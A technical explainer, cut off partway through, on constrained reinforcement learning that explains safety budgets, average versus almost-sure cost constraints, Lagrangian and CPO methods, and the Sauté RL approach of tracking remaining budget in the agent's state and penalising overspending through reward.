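# Tracking the remaining safety budget in an agent's state to enforce constraints through reward

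## Constrained reinforcement learning and what a safety budget means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning, which many researchers call safe reinforcement learning, adds a second signal, a safety cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. This limit is the agent's safety budget. One of several approaches to enforcing it, best known from *Sauté RL* by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), tells the agent how much of its budget remains and penalises it for exceeding it, so that an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm can learn to respect the limit. The approach is attractive because it aims to keep the agent within budget in every run, whereas most methods do so only on average.

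### Rewards, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of the agent's world. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

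The return is the total reward of a run. Most authors weight it by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away shrinks by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Bellman equation ties the best achievable value of one state to the values of the states that may come next:

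$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big] \Big).$$

It turns a long planning problem into a one-step choice, and under mild assumptions it also implies that the best policy needs to look only at the current state. Nearly all reinforcement learning algorithms lean on these two facts. (Sootla and colleagues write their theory for a task cost to be minimised. Their formulas appear here with a reward to be maximised, which flips signs and changes nothing else.)

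A constrained MDP adds a safety cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$, which the environment charges at each step and keeps separate from the reward, and a safety budget $d$, the total cost the agent may incur in one episode. What the cost measures is up to the designer. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a suite of simulated robot tasks for testing these algorithms, charge a robot for entering hazard zones, for bumping into pillars or for displacing fragile vases, and in some tasks for its speed. Write $C = \sum_t c(s_t,a_t)$ for the total safety cost of an episode. The usual problem is then

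$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d.$$

Theoretical papers often discount the safety cost as well as the reward, which fits badly with the everyday idea of a budget. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of the same collision at the start. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) drop the discount for one class of safety constraints, arguing that future threats often matter as much as the current one.

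### Four readings of the same limit

The constraint above contains an expectation, and the expectation is a choice. $C$ varies from run to run, because the environment is random, the policy may be random and the starting state may differ. "Stay within $d$" can therefore mean several things. Suppose a robot has a budget of 25, and suppose its policy produces ten equally likely episode costs:

0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 60, 85.

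| Reading | Formula | This policy, with $d = 25$ |
|---|---|---|
| On average (expected-cost constraint) | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | Average cost 24: passes |
| With high probability (chance constraint) | $\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \delta$ | Probability 0.2: fails at $\delta = 0.1$ |
| On the average of the worst runs (CVaR constraint) | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ | 72.5 at $\alpha = 0.8$: fails |
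| In every run (almost-sure constraint) | $\mathbb{P}(C \le d) = 1$ | Probability 0.8: fails |

The policy satisfies the first constraint with a little to spare, although one run in five uses more than twice the budget. The other runs use so little that the average stays within the budget.

A chance constraint limits how often a run may exceed the limit. The designer picks a tolerance $\delta$, and at $\delta = 0.2$ this policy would satisfy the constraint. (Chow and colleagues also count a run that lands exactly on the limit as a breach, which differs slightly from the form in the table.) The size of a breach has no effect, so if the run with a cost of 85 had a cost of 850 instead, the probability would still be 0.2.

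Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, takes the size into account. For a confidence level $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \nu, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The minimising $\nu$ is the value-at-risk, the lowest cost level that at least a share $\alpha$ of runs do not exceed. For the ten costs and $\alpha = 0.8$, that level is 20. The two worst runs exceed it by 40 and 65, so the expected overshoot across all ten runs is 10.5. Dividing by 0.2 gives 52.5, and adding 20 gives 72.5, the average of 60 and 85. In general, the formula averages the worst $1-\alpha$ share of runs. Chow and colleagues call this the worst "$\alpha$-fraction" in their text, which does not match the formula. With the 850 run in place of the 85, CVaR would rise to 455.

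The fourth reading, the almost-sure constraint, is the strictest, and Sootla and colleagues pursue it. They motivate it with aircraft, where a 0.99 probability of landing well may not be good enough. It is also the limiting case of the other two tail constraints, since the chance constraint becomes the almost-sure constraint at $\delta = 0$ and CVaR approaches the cost of the worst run as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha = 0$, CVaR is the average cost.

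Ten runs within budget do not show that a policy satisfies the constraint almost surely, because a policy that exceeds the budget in 1% of runs will pass a ten-run test about 90% of the time.

A policy can meet a damage limit on average and still exceed it in many runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of a tiny MDP in which the agent can go left, collecting one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and collect no more of either. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Under an average limit of 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step, so its expected damage is exactly 5. Both policies meet the average limit and earn an expected return of 5, so the average constraint gives no reason to prefer either. But the second policy exceeds 5 units of damage whenever the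 agent goes left six times in a row. This has probability $(5/6)^6$, or about one in three, and roughly 6 runs in 100 reach at least 15 units.

Tightening the limit on average cost makes the tail safer, up to a point. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a cap on the expected number also caps the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a suitable cost function can make the cumulative constraint imply the probabilistic one, though the two are still not equivalent. The cumulative constraint is more conservative. For example, a policy that goes wrong once in a thousand runs, and then spends 50 steps in unsafe states, has a failure probability of 0.001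 but an expected count of 0.05, so it would satisfy a limit of 0.01 on the probability but violate the same limit on the expected count. For a budget of 25, the analogous bound is Markov's inequality, $\mathbb{P}(C \ge d) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/d$. A designer who relied on it to keep breaches under 5% would have to hold the average cost to 1.25, a twentieth of the budget, and even a very small positive average would not rule out a rare disastrous run.

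Constraining the average cost is still appropriate for some problems. If the cost is wear on the joints of a thousand robots, the owner pays the total repair bill, which is the average times a thousand. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a constraint to hold with probability one can be too restrictive for some applications. The average is also popular partly because it is convenient. As Wachi and colleagues point out, an expected sum of costs has the same structure as an expected sum of rewards, so value functions apply to it directly.

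### How the usual methods hold the average

The simplest approach is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and train as usual, but the multiple is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and accumulated very large costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

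Lagrangian methods learn the coefficient instead. They put the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d\big),$$

and then alternate between two steps. The agent improves its policy against the current $\lambda$, and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ according to the average cost $\hat{C}$ of recent runs:

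$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{C}_k - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the runs cost too much on average, the multiplier goes up; if they come in under budget, it drifts back towards zero. For any fixed $\lambda$, and with the same discounting for both signals, the agent faces an ordinary MDP whose reward is $r - \lambda c$, so any standard algorithm will serve.

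But $\lambda$ changes during training, and the reward changes with it. A step that earns 1 unit of reward and 1 of safety cost is worth 1 to the agent when $\lambda = 0$, 0.5 when $\lambda = 0.5$, and $-1$ when $\lambda = 2$. The same action in the same state can therefore be worth taking early in training and worth avoiding later, and value estimates learned under the old multiplier are out of date under the new one. The multiplier has to change because nobody knows the right exchange rate between reward and cost in advance, and because that rate depends on what the agent has learned to do. When the four-legged robot first learned to run, around the 350th training iteration, its costs rose faster than the multiplier could follow. Proofs of convergence typically assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, and *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian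 Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) observes that this implies many constraint-violating iterations before the penalty takes full effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a Lagrangian method does not guarantee zero violations during learning.

Stooke and colleagues also explain why the cost tends to swing around the limit. The update above adds up past violations, which makes it what control engineers call an integral controller. While the average cost is above $d$ the multiplier keeps growing, even if the cost is already falling, so it peaks just as the cost crosses the limit, and by then the penalty is too strong. The cost drops well below the budget, the multiplier unwinds, and the cycle starts again. Their remedy borrows the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller from engineering:

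$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta = \hat{C} - d$ is the current violation, $I$ is the running sum of violations, which never falls below zero, and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The user sets the three gains, $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and shrinks as the violation does, while the derivative term adds to the penalty when the cost is still rising towards the limit. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term damped oscillations and made results less sensitive to $K_I$ in every task where they tested it. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that PID versions still oscillate and that good gains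 rarely transfer from one task to another. Their findings call for some caution because they are proposing a replacement, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes instability as a widely recognised problem of methods with a single multiplier.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, computes a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over from the last. Each update looks for the policy with the best estimated return that meets two conditions. Its estimated average cost must be within $d$, and it must lie in a "trust region" around the old policy. The region's radius $\delta$ (a different quantity from the tolerance in the chance constraint) limits the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the two policies' action probabilities differ. The new policy must stay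 close because the estimates come from runs of the old policy and are reliable only near it. CPO solves a simplified version of this problem, in which the return and cost are linear in the policy's parameters, then checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary. If no policy in the trust region meets the cost condition, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

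Achiam and colleagues prove a ceiling on the average discounted cost after each exact update:

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's next action changes the expected long-run cost relative to the old policy. The guarantee covers every step of training, which the Lagrangian methods cannot claim, but it is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the second term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. In practice the authors add a margin, charging the agent extra for a high predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

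CPO and both Lagrangian methods measure violation by the average cost. Even without oscillation or estimation error, any of them could still return the policy with the ten costs above, where two runs in ten go far over the limit. The multiplier responds to the average of a batch of runs, so a run that exceeds the limit may not receive a penalty large enough to make doing so worse than staying within it. The alternative is to fix the reward before training and penalize each run that exceeds the limit. This raises the question of whether reward alone, with no multiplier or separate constraint, can enforce the limit on every run.

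## Why the agent must know how much budget is left

For a reward to keep every run within the limit, the agent must be able to tell whether a run can incur more safety cost without exceeding that limit. The ordinary state often lacks this information, as a two-step task with a safety budget of 3 shows.

A robot first crosses a stretch of ground that is equally likely to be rough or smooth. Rough ground adds a safety cost of 2, and smooth ground adds none. The robot then reaches a junction that looks the same after rough or smooth ground. There it chooses between a shortcut, with a reward of 10 and a safety cost of 2, and a detour, with a reward of 4 and no safety cost. Taking the shortcut after rough ground brings the total cost to 4, which is over budget. Every other run has a total cost of 2 or less.

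| Policy at the junction | Average reward | Average cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 10 | 3 | 1 in 2 |
| Always take the detour | 4 | 1 | none |
| Toss a coin | 7 | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| Shortcut after smooth ground, detour after rough | 7 | 2 | none |

Under an expected-cost constraint, the robot should always take the shortcut. This earns 10, the most any policy can earn, at an average cost of exactly 3, but half of the runs go over budget.

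Under an almost-sure constraint, the best policy depends on whether the robot can observe its remaining budget. If it cannot, it must take the shortcut with the same probability $p$ after rough and smooth ground, so it exceeds its budget in a fraction $p/2$ of runs. Only $p = 0$ satisfies the constraint, so the robot always takes the detour and earns a reward of 4. If it can observe its remaining budget, it sees 1 unit left after rough ground and 3 after smooth. It then takes the shortcut only when it has 3 left, and earns an average reward of 7 without ever exceeding its budget.

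The coin toss matches this policy on both averages, but the budget-aware robot takes the shortcut only in runs with enough budget left for it. Lowering the average limit would not achieve this. To keep a robot that doesn't know its remaining budget from exceeding it, the designer would have to cut the limit to 1, the average cost of the ground alone, and the reward would fall to 4. A penalty for exceeding the budget would not be enough either, because it would make the shortcut less attractive after smooth ground as well as after rough.

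### Policies that ignore past costs

In an ordinary MDP, the best policy needs only the current state. This is still true under an expected-cost constraint, although the best policy may have to choose its actions at random. Under an almost-sure constraint, the current state is no longer enough, because whether the agent can accept another unit of cost depends on how much it has already incurred, and two runs can reach the same state with different totals.

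*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* calls a class of policies adequate if, for every policy that meets the constraint, including those that use the entire past, the class contains one that also meets it and earns the same expected return. Stationary policies, which apply the same rule to the current state at every step, are not adequate. In the left-or-right task described earlier, a stationary policy that goes left with any probability $p > 0$ exceeds the damage limit of 5 with probability $p^6$. The only stationary policy that meets the constraint therefore always goes right and earns nothing.

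McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward by not tracking its budget. Their constraint requires the running total of cost to stay within the budget at every step, with probability one. When costs are never negative, this is equivalent to the almost-sure constraint on the final total. In their example, which has the same structure as the rough-ground task, a random first cost uses up either the whole budget or none of it, with equal probability. The agent can then collect a reward of $x$ at a cost equal to the whole budget, or decline. A policy that remembers the first cost earns $x/2$ on average. A policy that does not remember it must always decline to satisfy the constraint, so it earns nothing, however large $x$ is.

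McMahan and Zhu also use this example to show how policies built for other constraints can exceed the budget. Under an average constraint, the best policy without memory takes the reward half the time and uses twice the budget in a quarter of its runs. Under a chance constraint, an agent that is already over the limit has no reason to stop incurring cost.

Almost-sure constraints simplify the problem in one respect, since the agent does not need to randomise. McMahan and Zhu start from any randomised policy that meets the constraint. In each situation, they choose the action with the highest expected return among those the policy might have taken. The expected return cannot fall, and no run goes over budget because every run of the new policy was already possible under the old one.

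From its history, the agent needs to remember only the total cost so far or, if the budget is known, the amount left. If two runs reach the same state with the same amount left, the same continuations are safe for both and earn the same reward. Remembering the whole history would be impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* proves that stationary policies are enough once the state includes the remaining budget, for finite MDPs in which each step does either one unit of damage or none. In the enlarged process, a breach happens in a single step, when damage occurs with no budget left. Requiring this event to have probability zero is the same as requiring its expected count to be zero, which is an expected-cost constraint, and stationary policies suffice for such constraints. McMahan and Zhu prove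 a similar result for costs of varying size over a fixed number of steps, with policies that also depend on the step number.

### Crossing paths

The same problem arises in navigation. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022), a follow-up to *Sauté RL* that introduced a method called Simmer, describes a robot that has to cross a hazardous region to reach its goal. The robot incurs a safety cost for every unit of time it spends in the region. A green route and a blue route both stay within budget, and they cross at one point. A robot at the crossing has to know which route it took to get there, because switching from the green route to the blue one would exceed the budget.

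Suppose a robot has a safety budget of 10 units and can take either of two routes that meet at a crossing. The green route uses 7 units before the crossing and 2 after it, and the blue route uses 2 before and 7 after, so staying on either route uses 9. Switching from green to blue uses 14, which exceeds the budget, while switching from blue to green uses 4. A policy that receives only the robot's position must act the same way at the crossing whichever route the robot took. If the policy also receives the remaining budget, it can tell the two cases apart, because 3 units are left after green and 8 after blue. It doesn't need a map of the routes or a record of where the robot has been.

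How much an agent benefits from seeing its remaining budget depends on the task. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues trained a version of their method that kept the penalty for overspending but did not show the agent its remaining budget. With a budget of 40 on a simulated double pendulum, a jointed pole that the agent must keep balanced, this version was too cautious. Its safety costs were much lower than those of the full method, but it performed the task significantly worse. On a simpler task, swinging up a single pendulum, the version without the budget remained competitive. They attribute this to the test runs all starting from nearly the same position, which left the agent with a similar amount of budget at any given moment in each run, so observing it would have told the agent little. They warn that experiments of this kind can easily hide the effect of observing the budget.

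### Deriving the update rule

When the safety cost is not discounted, updating the remaining budget means subtracting each cost as it arrives. The theory in *Sauté RL* covers discounted costs, which take slightly more work. Let $\gamma_c$ be the discount factor for the safety cost, which may differ from the discount factor for the reward, and write $c_t$ for $c(s_t,a_t)$. The constraint on a run is

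$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_c^t\, c_t \le d.$$

Costs are never negative, so the running sum never falls, and once it exceeds $d$ it stays above $d$. The constraint on the whole run therefore holds if and only if the running sum is within $d$ at every step. This replaces one condition with infinitely many, but the agent can check each of them as it goes.

The discounted budget left before step $t$ is

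$$w_t = d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma_c^k\, c_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma_c^t\, c_t.$$

This update depends on the step number $t$, since the same collision uses up less of $w$ at step 500 than at step 5. An agent that observed $w_t$ would need a clock as well. Sootla and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling. Define the remaining budget as $z_t = w_t / \gamma_c^t$. Then

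$$z_{t+1} = \frac{w_t - \gamma_c^t\, c_t}{\gamma_c^{t+1}} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

The step number no longer appears. Because $\gamma_c^t$ is positive, $z_t$ has the same sign as $w_t$, so the constraint is that $z_t \ge 0$ at every step.

The rescaled quantity $z_t$ is also the budget for the same problem started afresh at step $t$. Dividing the constraint by $\gamma_c^t$ shows that the whole run stays within budget exactly when the costs from step $t$ onwards, with discounting restarted at that step, add up to no more than $z_t$.

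The update makes the pair $(s_t, z_t)$ Markovian. The probability of each next state $s_{t+1}$ depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The next remaining budget $z_{t+1}$ depends on $z_t$ and $c_t$, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ determine $c_t$. Nothing earlier matters, and neither does the way in which $z_t$ reached its value. In the Simmer paper, Sootla and colleagues let the cost depend on the next state as well. The pair is still Markovian, since the current pair and the action fix the joint probabilities of the next state and the next budget. (*Sauté RL* at one point calls these transitions "non-stationary", apparently by mistake, because the same paper derives the rescaling to make the update independent of time.)

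In the rough-ground task with $\gamma_c = 1$, $z$ starts at 3 and is 1 or 3 at the junction. The shortcut reduces it to $-1$ or 1. Once $z$ is negative it stays negative, because subtracting a nonnegative cost and dividing by a positive number cannot make it positive again. The sign of $z$ therefore shows at every step whether the run has gone over budget. If costs could be negative, $z$ could become positive again after going below zero. McMahan and Zhu give an example with negative costs, in which a car's fuel use is the cost, its tank capacity is the budget and a refuelling stop has a negative cost.

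### Discounting and normalisation

With $\gamma_c$ below 1, the remaining budget $z$ grows whenever the agent avoids cost. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, each step without cost multiplies $z$ by about 1.01, so a budget of 25 becomes about 68 after 100 such steps, 3,800 after 500 and 579,000 after 1,000. This growth is consistent with the constraint because later costs count for less, so the same allowance covers more of them.

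However, the constraint does not cap the undiscounted total. An agent with $z = 25$ and $\gamma_c = 0.99$ can incur a cost of 0.25 at every step indefinitely, because its remaining budget stays at $(25 - 0.25)/0.99 = 25$. Its discounted cost never exceeds 25, but after 1,000 steps its undiscounted total is 250, ten times the nominal budget.

Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount to 1 in all their experiments with Sauté, while the value for the other algorithms varied, with 0.99 as the default. They don't explain the choice, but there are probably two reasons. A discount of 1 makes the variable track the undiscounted total. It also prevents the variable from growing by a factor of thousands within an episode, which would make it hard for a neural network to learn from. Their formal definition of a constrained MDP requires a safety discount strictly below 1, so the experiments fall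 just outside it, though the definition in the Simmer paper allows a value of 1. The derivation of the update rule also works at $\gamma_c = 1$ and gives $z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$.

In their implementation, Sootla and colleagues also divide the remaining budget by $d$:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t/d}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = 1.$$

When the safety discount $\gamma_c$ is 1, $z$ is the fraction of the budget left, so tasks with budgets of 3 and 300 both start from 1. (A budget of zero does not work, because the formula divides by the budget.) The paper's statement that the normalised variable is "always between zero and one" is true only if $\gamma_c = 1$ and the run has not yet gone over budget. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a single step without cost takes $z$ to about 1.01, and further cost-free steps keep raising it. In the rough-ground task, rough ground takes $z$ from 1 to 1/3, and the shortcut then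 takes it to $-1/3$. The method depends on negative values, since they trigger the penalty.

### Origins in control theory

Sootla and colleagues trace the idea to Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005), in *Nonlinear Control Synthesis under Double Constraints*. Control theory studies how to steer a physical system, usually one whose equations the designer knows. Daryin and Kurzhanski were interested in systems with two limits at once, such as a vehicle that can manoeuvre only so sharply and carries only so much fuel. They write the system as

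$$\dot{x}(t) = A(t)\,x(t) + B(t)\,u(t) + C(t)\,v(t), \qquad \dot{k}(t) = -\lVert u(t) \rVert^2_{R(t)}.$$

Here $x$ is the position of the system, $u$ is the control and $v$ is a disturbance that the designer cannot predict but can bound. The manoeuvring limit restricts $u$ at each moment. The fuel limit becomes a reserve $k$, which falls at a rate equal to a weighted square of $u$. Integrating the second equation shows that $k(t) \ge 0$ throughout exactly when the total control effort, the integral of this rate, stays within the initial reserve $k(t_0)$. This is the undiscounted budget update in continuous time, with effort in place of safety cost. The control strategy depends on the time, the position and the reserve.

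They wanted to guarantee, without using probabilities, that the system would enter a target set no later than a fixed time, whatever the disturbance did. They assumed that the designer knows the matrices and the bounds on the control and the disturbance. In *Sauté RL* the system is random, and the agent has to learn how it behaves by trial and error.

Daryin and Kurzhanski cite work from 1965 on the fuel problem without disturbances. Their 2001 paper, *Nonlinear Control Synthesis under Two Types of Constraints*, solved a problem with both kinds of limit by dynamic programming, the method behind the Bellman equation. In reinforcement learning, Chow and colleagues had already used the same discounted update in their work on CVaR, but they started the variable from a tail threshold instead of the budget.

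In their 2005 formulation, Daryin and Kurzhanski require every feedback strategy to set the control to zero once the reserve is negative, much as an engine stops when the fuel runs out. This does not carry over to reinforcement learning, where an agent that has used up its safety budget can usually keep taking actions that count against the budget. Nothing in the environment stops it, so its reward has to discourage those actions.

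## Turning the budget constraint into a reward

With the remaining budget $z$ in the state, staying within budget means keeping $z_t \ge 0$ at every step. This is still a constraint, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm cannot handle one. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* keeps it as a separate condition. Sootla and colleagues move it into the reward:

$$\tilde r_\infty(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0,\\ -\infty & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

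The agent then maximises the expected discounted sum of $\tilde r_\infty$ without a separate constraint. A run that stays within budget has the same return as before, while one that exceeds the budget at any point has a return of $-\infty$.

The reward function can judge a run from the current value of $z$, without waiting for the run to end, because costs are nonnegative and an overspent budget never recovers. (With negative costs, the reshaped reward would also punish runs that dipped below zero and recovered.)

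The safety cost and its discount factor now appear only in the rule that updates $z$, not in the objective. Sootla and colleagues call this budget-augmented MDP the Sauté MDP, from "safety augmented". Since only the environment has changed, they implement the method as a wrapper, a layer of code around the simulator that tracks $z$, adds it to the agent's observations and changes the reward. The learning algorithm stays essentially the same.

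### The rough-ground task again

This example uses the rough-ground task, with its budget of 3, and runs that last one step beyond the junction. The agent is at the goal for that step, where it earns no more reward and uses no more of the budget. The table below shows the undiscounted results of the four possible runs. Its last column replaces the infinite penalty with a penalty of 5.

| Ground | Choice | $z$ at the junction | $z$ at the goal | Return, infinite penalty | Return, penalty of 5 |
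|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | Shortcut | 1 | −1 | $-\infty$ | 5 |
| Rough | Detour | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Smooth | Shortcut | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Smooth | Detour | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With the infinite penalty, the best choice is the detour when $z = 1$ and the shortcut when $z = 3$, for an average of 7. This is the budget-aware policy found earlier, and the agent now reaches it by maximising reward alone. A policy that takes the shortcut after rough ground even once in a million runs has an expected return of $-\infty$.

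### The link to the Lagrangian, and the first theorem

The infinite penalty is closely related to the Lagrangian multiplier. For a single run with return $R$ and total safety cost $C$, the Lagrangian is $R - \lambda(C-d)$. Suppose we minimize it over $\lambda \ge 0$. If $C \le d$, the minimum is $R$, reached at $\lambda = 0$. If $C > d$, the Lagrangian falls without bound as $\lambda$ grows. The reshaped reward has the same two possible outcomes, $R$ and $-\infty$. A Lagrangian method searches for a finite multiplier by gradual adjustment, whereas the reshaped reward builds the result of this minimization into every run.

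Sootla and colleagues' first theorem applies to deterministic tasks. It states that a policy that is optimal for the constrained problem, its Lagrangian form or the reshaped problem is optimal for all three, provided that at least one policy stays within budget. If none does, every policy has a return of $-\infty$ in the reshaped problem and is therefore optimal there, while the constrained problem has no solution.

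The equivalence does not hold for random tasks with a constraint on the average cost, because the multiplier then depends on the expected cost. In the rough-ground task, the best policy earns 10 under the average constraint and 7 under the reshaped reward. The equivalence can fail even in a deterministic environment, because the policy may choose actions at random, as in the left-or-right task.

### A finite penalty

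A computer cannot learn from infinite penalties. One overspent run in a batch would make the batch's average return $-\infty$, and nothing in the average would then distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Sootla and colleagues therefore use a finite penalty size $n$:

$$\tilde r_n(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

The penalty replaces the reward; the agent does not receive both. Every step after a breach also pays $-n$, whatever the agent does. In a task that never ends, the value of any overspent state is therefore $-n/(1-\gamma)$, which is $-10{,}000$ for $n = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that has overspent has no reason to finish its task, and no reason to avoid further damage either. (If it can end the episode early, it has a reason to do that, since the penalties then stop.)

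Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticise this flat penalty. Because it is the same whether a run exceeds the budget by 1 unit or by 100, the agent may learn little from its violations about how to reduce them. They propose a rival method, but their objection follows directly from the formula. The flat penalty does match the goal of an almost-sure constraint, which treats all breaches as equally unacceptable. During training, however, most policies still overspend, and the agent would benefit from knowing which of them overspend less.

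### The second theorem

The second theorem concerns the problem with finite $n$ and now allows randomness. It rests on three assumptions, which Sootla and colleagues state for a task cost. For a reward, they are as follows.

1. The reshaped reward is bounded, never positive, and upper semi-continuous, which means that it may jump up at a point but not down. (For the task cost, the condition is lower semi-continuity.)
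2. The set of actions is compact. For actions described by a list of numbers, this means that the set is bounded and includes its own edges.
3. The transitions are weakly continuous, so a small change in the state, the remaining budget or the action changes the probabilities of what comes next only slightly.

In a task that never ends, the condition that rewards are never positive can be met without changing the ranking of policies, because subtracting a constant from every reward, including the penalty, lowers every policy's value by the same amount.

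Under these assumptions, the theorem has two parts. First, for every finite $n$ the optimal value function satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V_n^*(s,z) = \max_a \Big( \tilde r_n(s,z,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',z'}\big[V_n^*(s',z')\big] \Big),$$

and an optimal policy needs only $s$ and $z$. This is what licenses the use of standard algorithms, most of which learn a value function from some version of this equation. Second, as $n$ grows, the values $V_n^*$ fall steadily towards $V_\infty^*$, the best value under the infinite penalty.

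Sootla and colleagues take both parts from a 1992 paper by Hernández-Lerma and Muñoz de Ozak on discounted control problems, and their proof consists of checking that its conditions hold. Half of the convergence result is easy to see. Increasing $n$ never raises the return of a fixed policy, so it never raises the best return either. The best return is also at least $V_\infty^*$ for every $n$, because no finite penalty is harsher than the infinite one. The best returns therefore converge to a limit that is at least $V_\infty^*$.

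The harder half is to show that the limit is not above $V_\infty^*$, which can fail without the assumptions. Suppose that an agent chooses an action $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, which earns 1 and leads to an overspend with probability $1/k$. Under a finite penalty of $n$, applied once, action $k$ has value $1 - n/k$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows. The optimal value is therefore 1 for every $n$, because the agent can offset a larger penalty by choosing a larger $k$. Under the infinite penalty, every action has value $-\infty$. Compactness rules out this gap by requiring the action set to include the limiting action, which never overspends, so the infinite-penalty problem also has value 1.

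Semi-continuity depends on details of the reshaped reward. The agent receives its ordinary reward at $z = 0$ and $-n$ just below zero, so the reward jumps up at the boundary. The assumption allows this as long as $-n$ is no greater than the ordinary reward there. If the agent received its ordinary reward only when $z > 0$, the reward would drop at zero, and there might be no best policy. For example, if an agent can use any amount of its budget and earns one unit of reward per unit used, it should use as much as possible short of the whole budget, but there is no largest such amount.

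The third assumption is more restrictive than it looks because it covers the next remaining budget as well as the next state. The budget $z$ changes by exactly the safety cost, so if the cost jumps, so does $z$. Sootla and colleagues call their assumptions rather mild, and give the example of a next state with Gaussian noise whose mean and variance change continuously. But the cost they define for a simulated robot arm drops from 75 to 0 at a distance of 0.5 from a marked point, and a fixed cost for entering a hazard zone jumps in the same way. The theorem as stated does not cover such tasks. This probably matters little in practice, since a designer could smooth the edge of the cost over a tiny distance, and the assumption holds automatically in a finite MDP.

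Sootla and colleagues do not claim a Bellman equation for the infinite penalty. They note that the result they rely on would need further assumptions, since the reward is no longer bounded. Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite an earlier proof that dynamic programming cannot optimise an all-or-nothing score of a run's discounted total when runs never end, and they conclude that almost-sure constraints can be a problem for dynamic programming. This does not contradict the theorem, whose Bellman equation is for finite $n$, but it means that the standard algorithms are not known to solve the problem with the exact constraint.

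### The third theorem and its proof

By the third theorem, if the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ with a finite value, then $\pi^*$ also maximises the original reward under the almost-sure constraint that $z_t \ge 0$ at every step with probability one.

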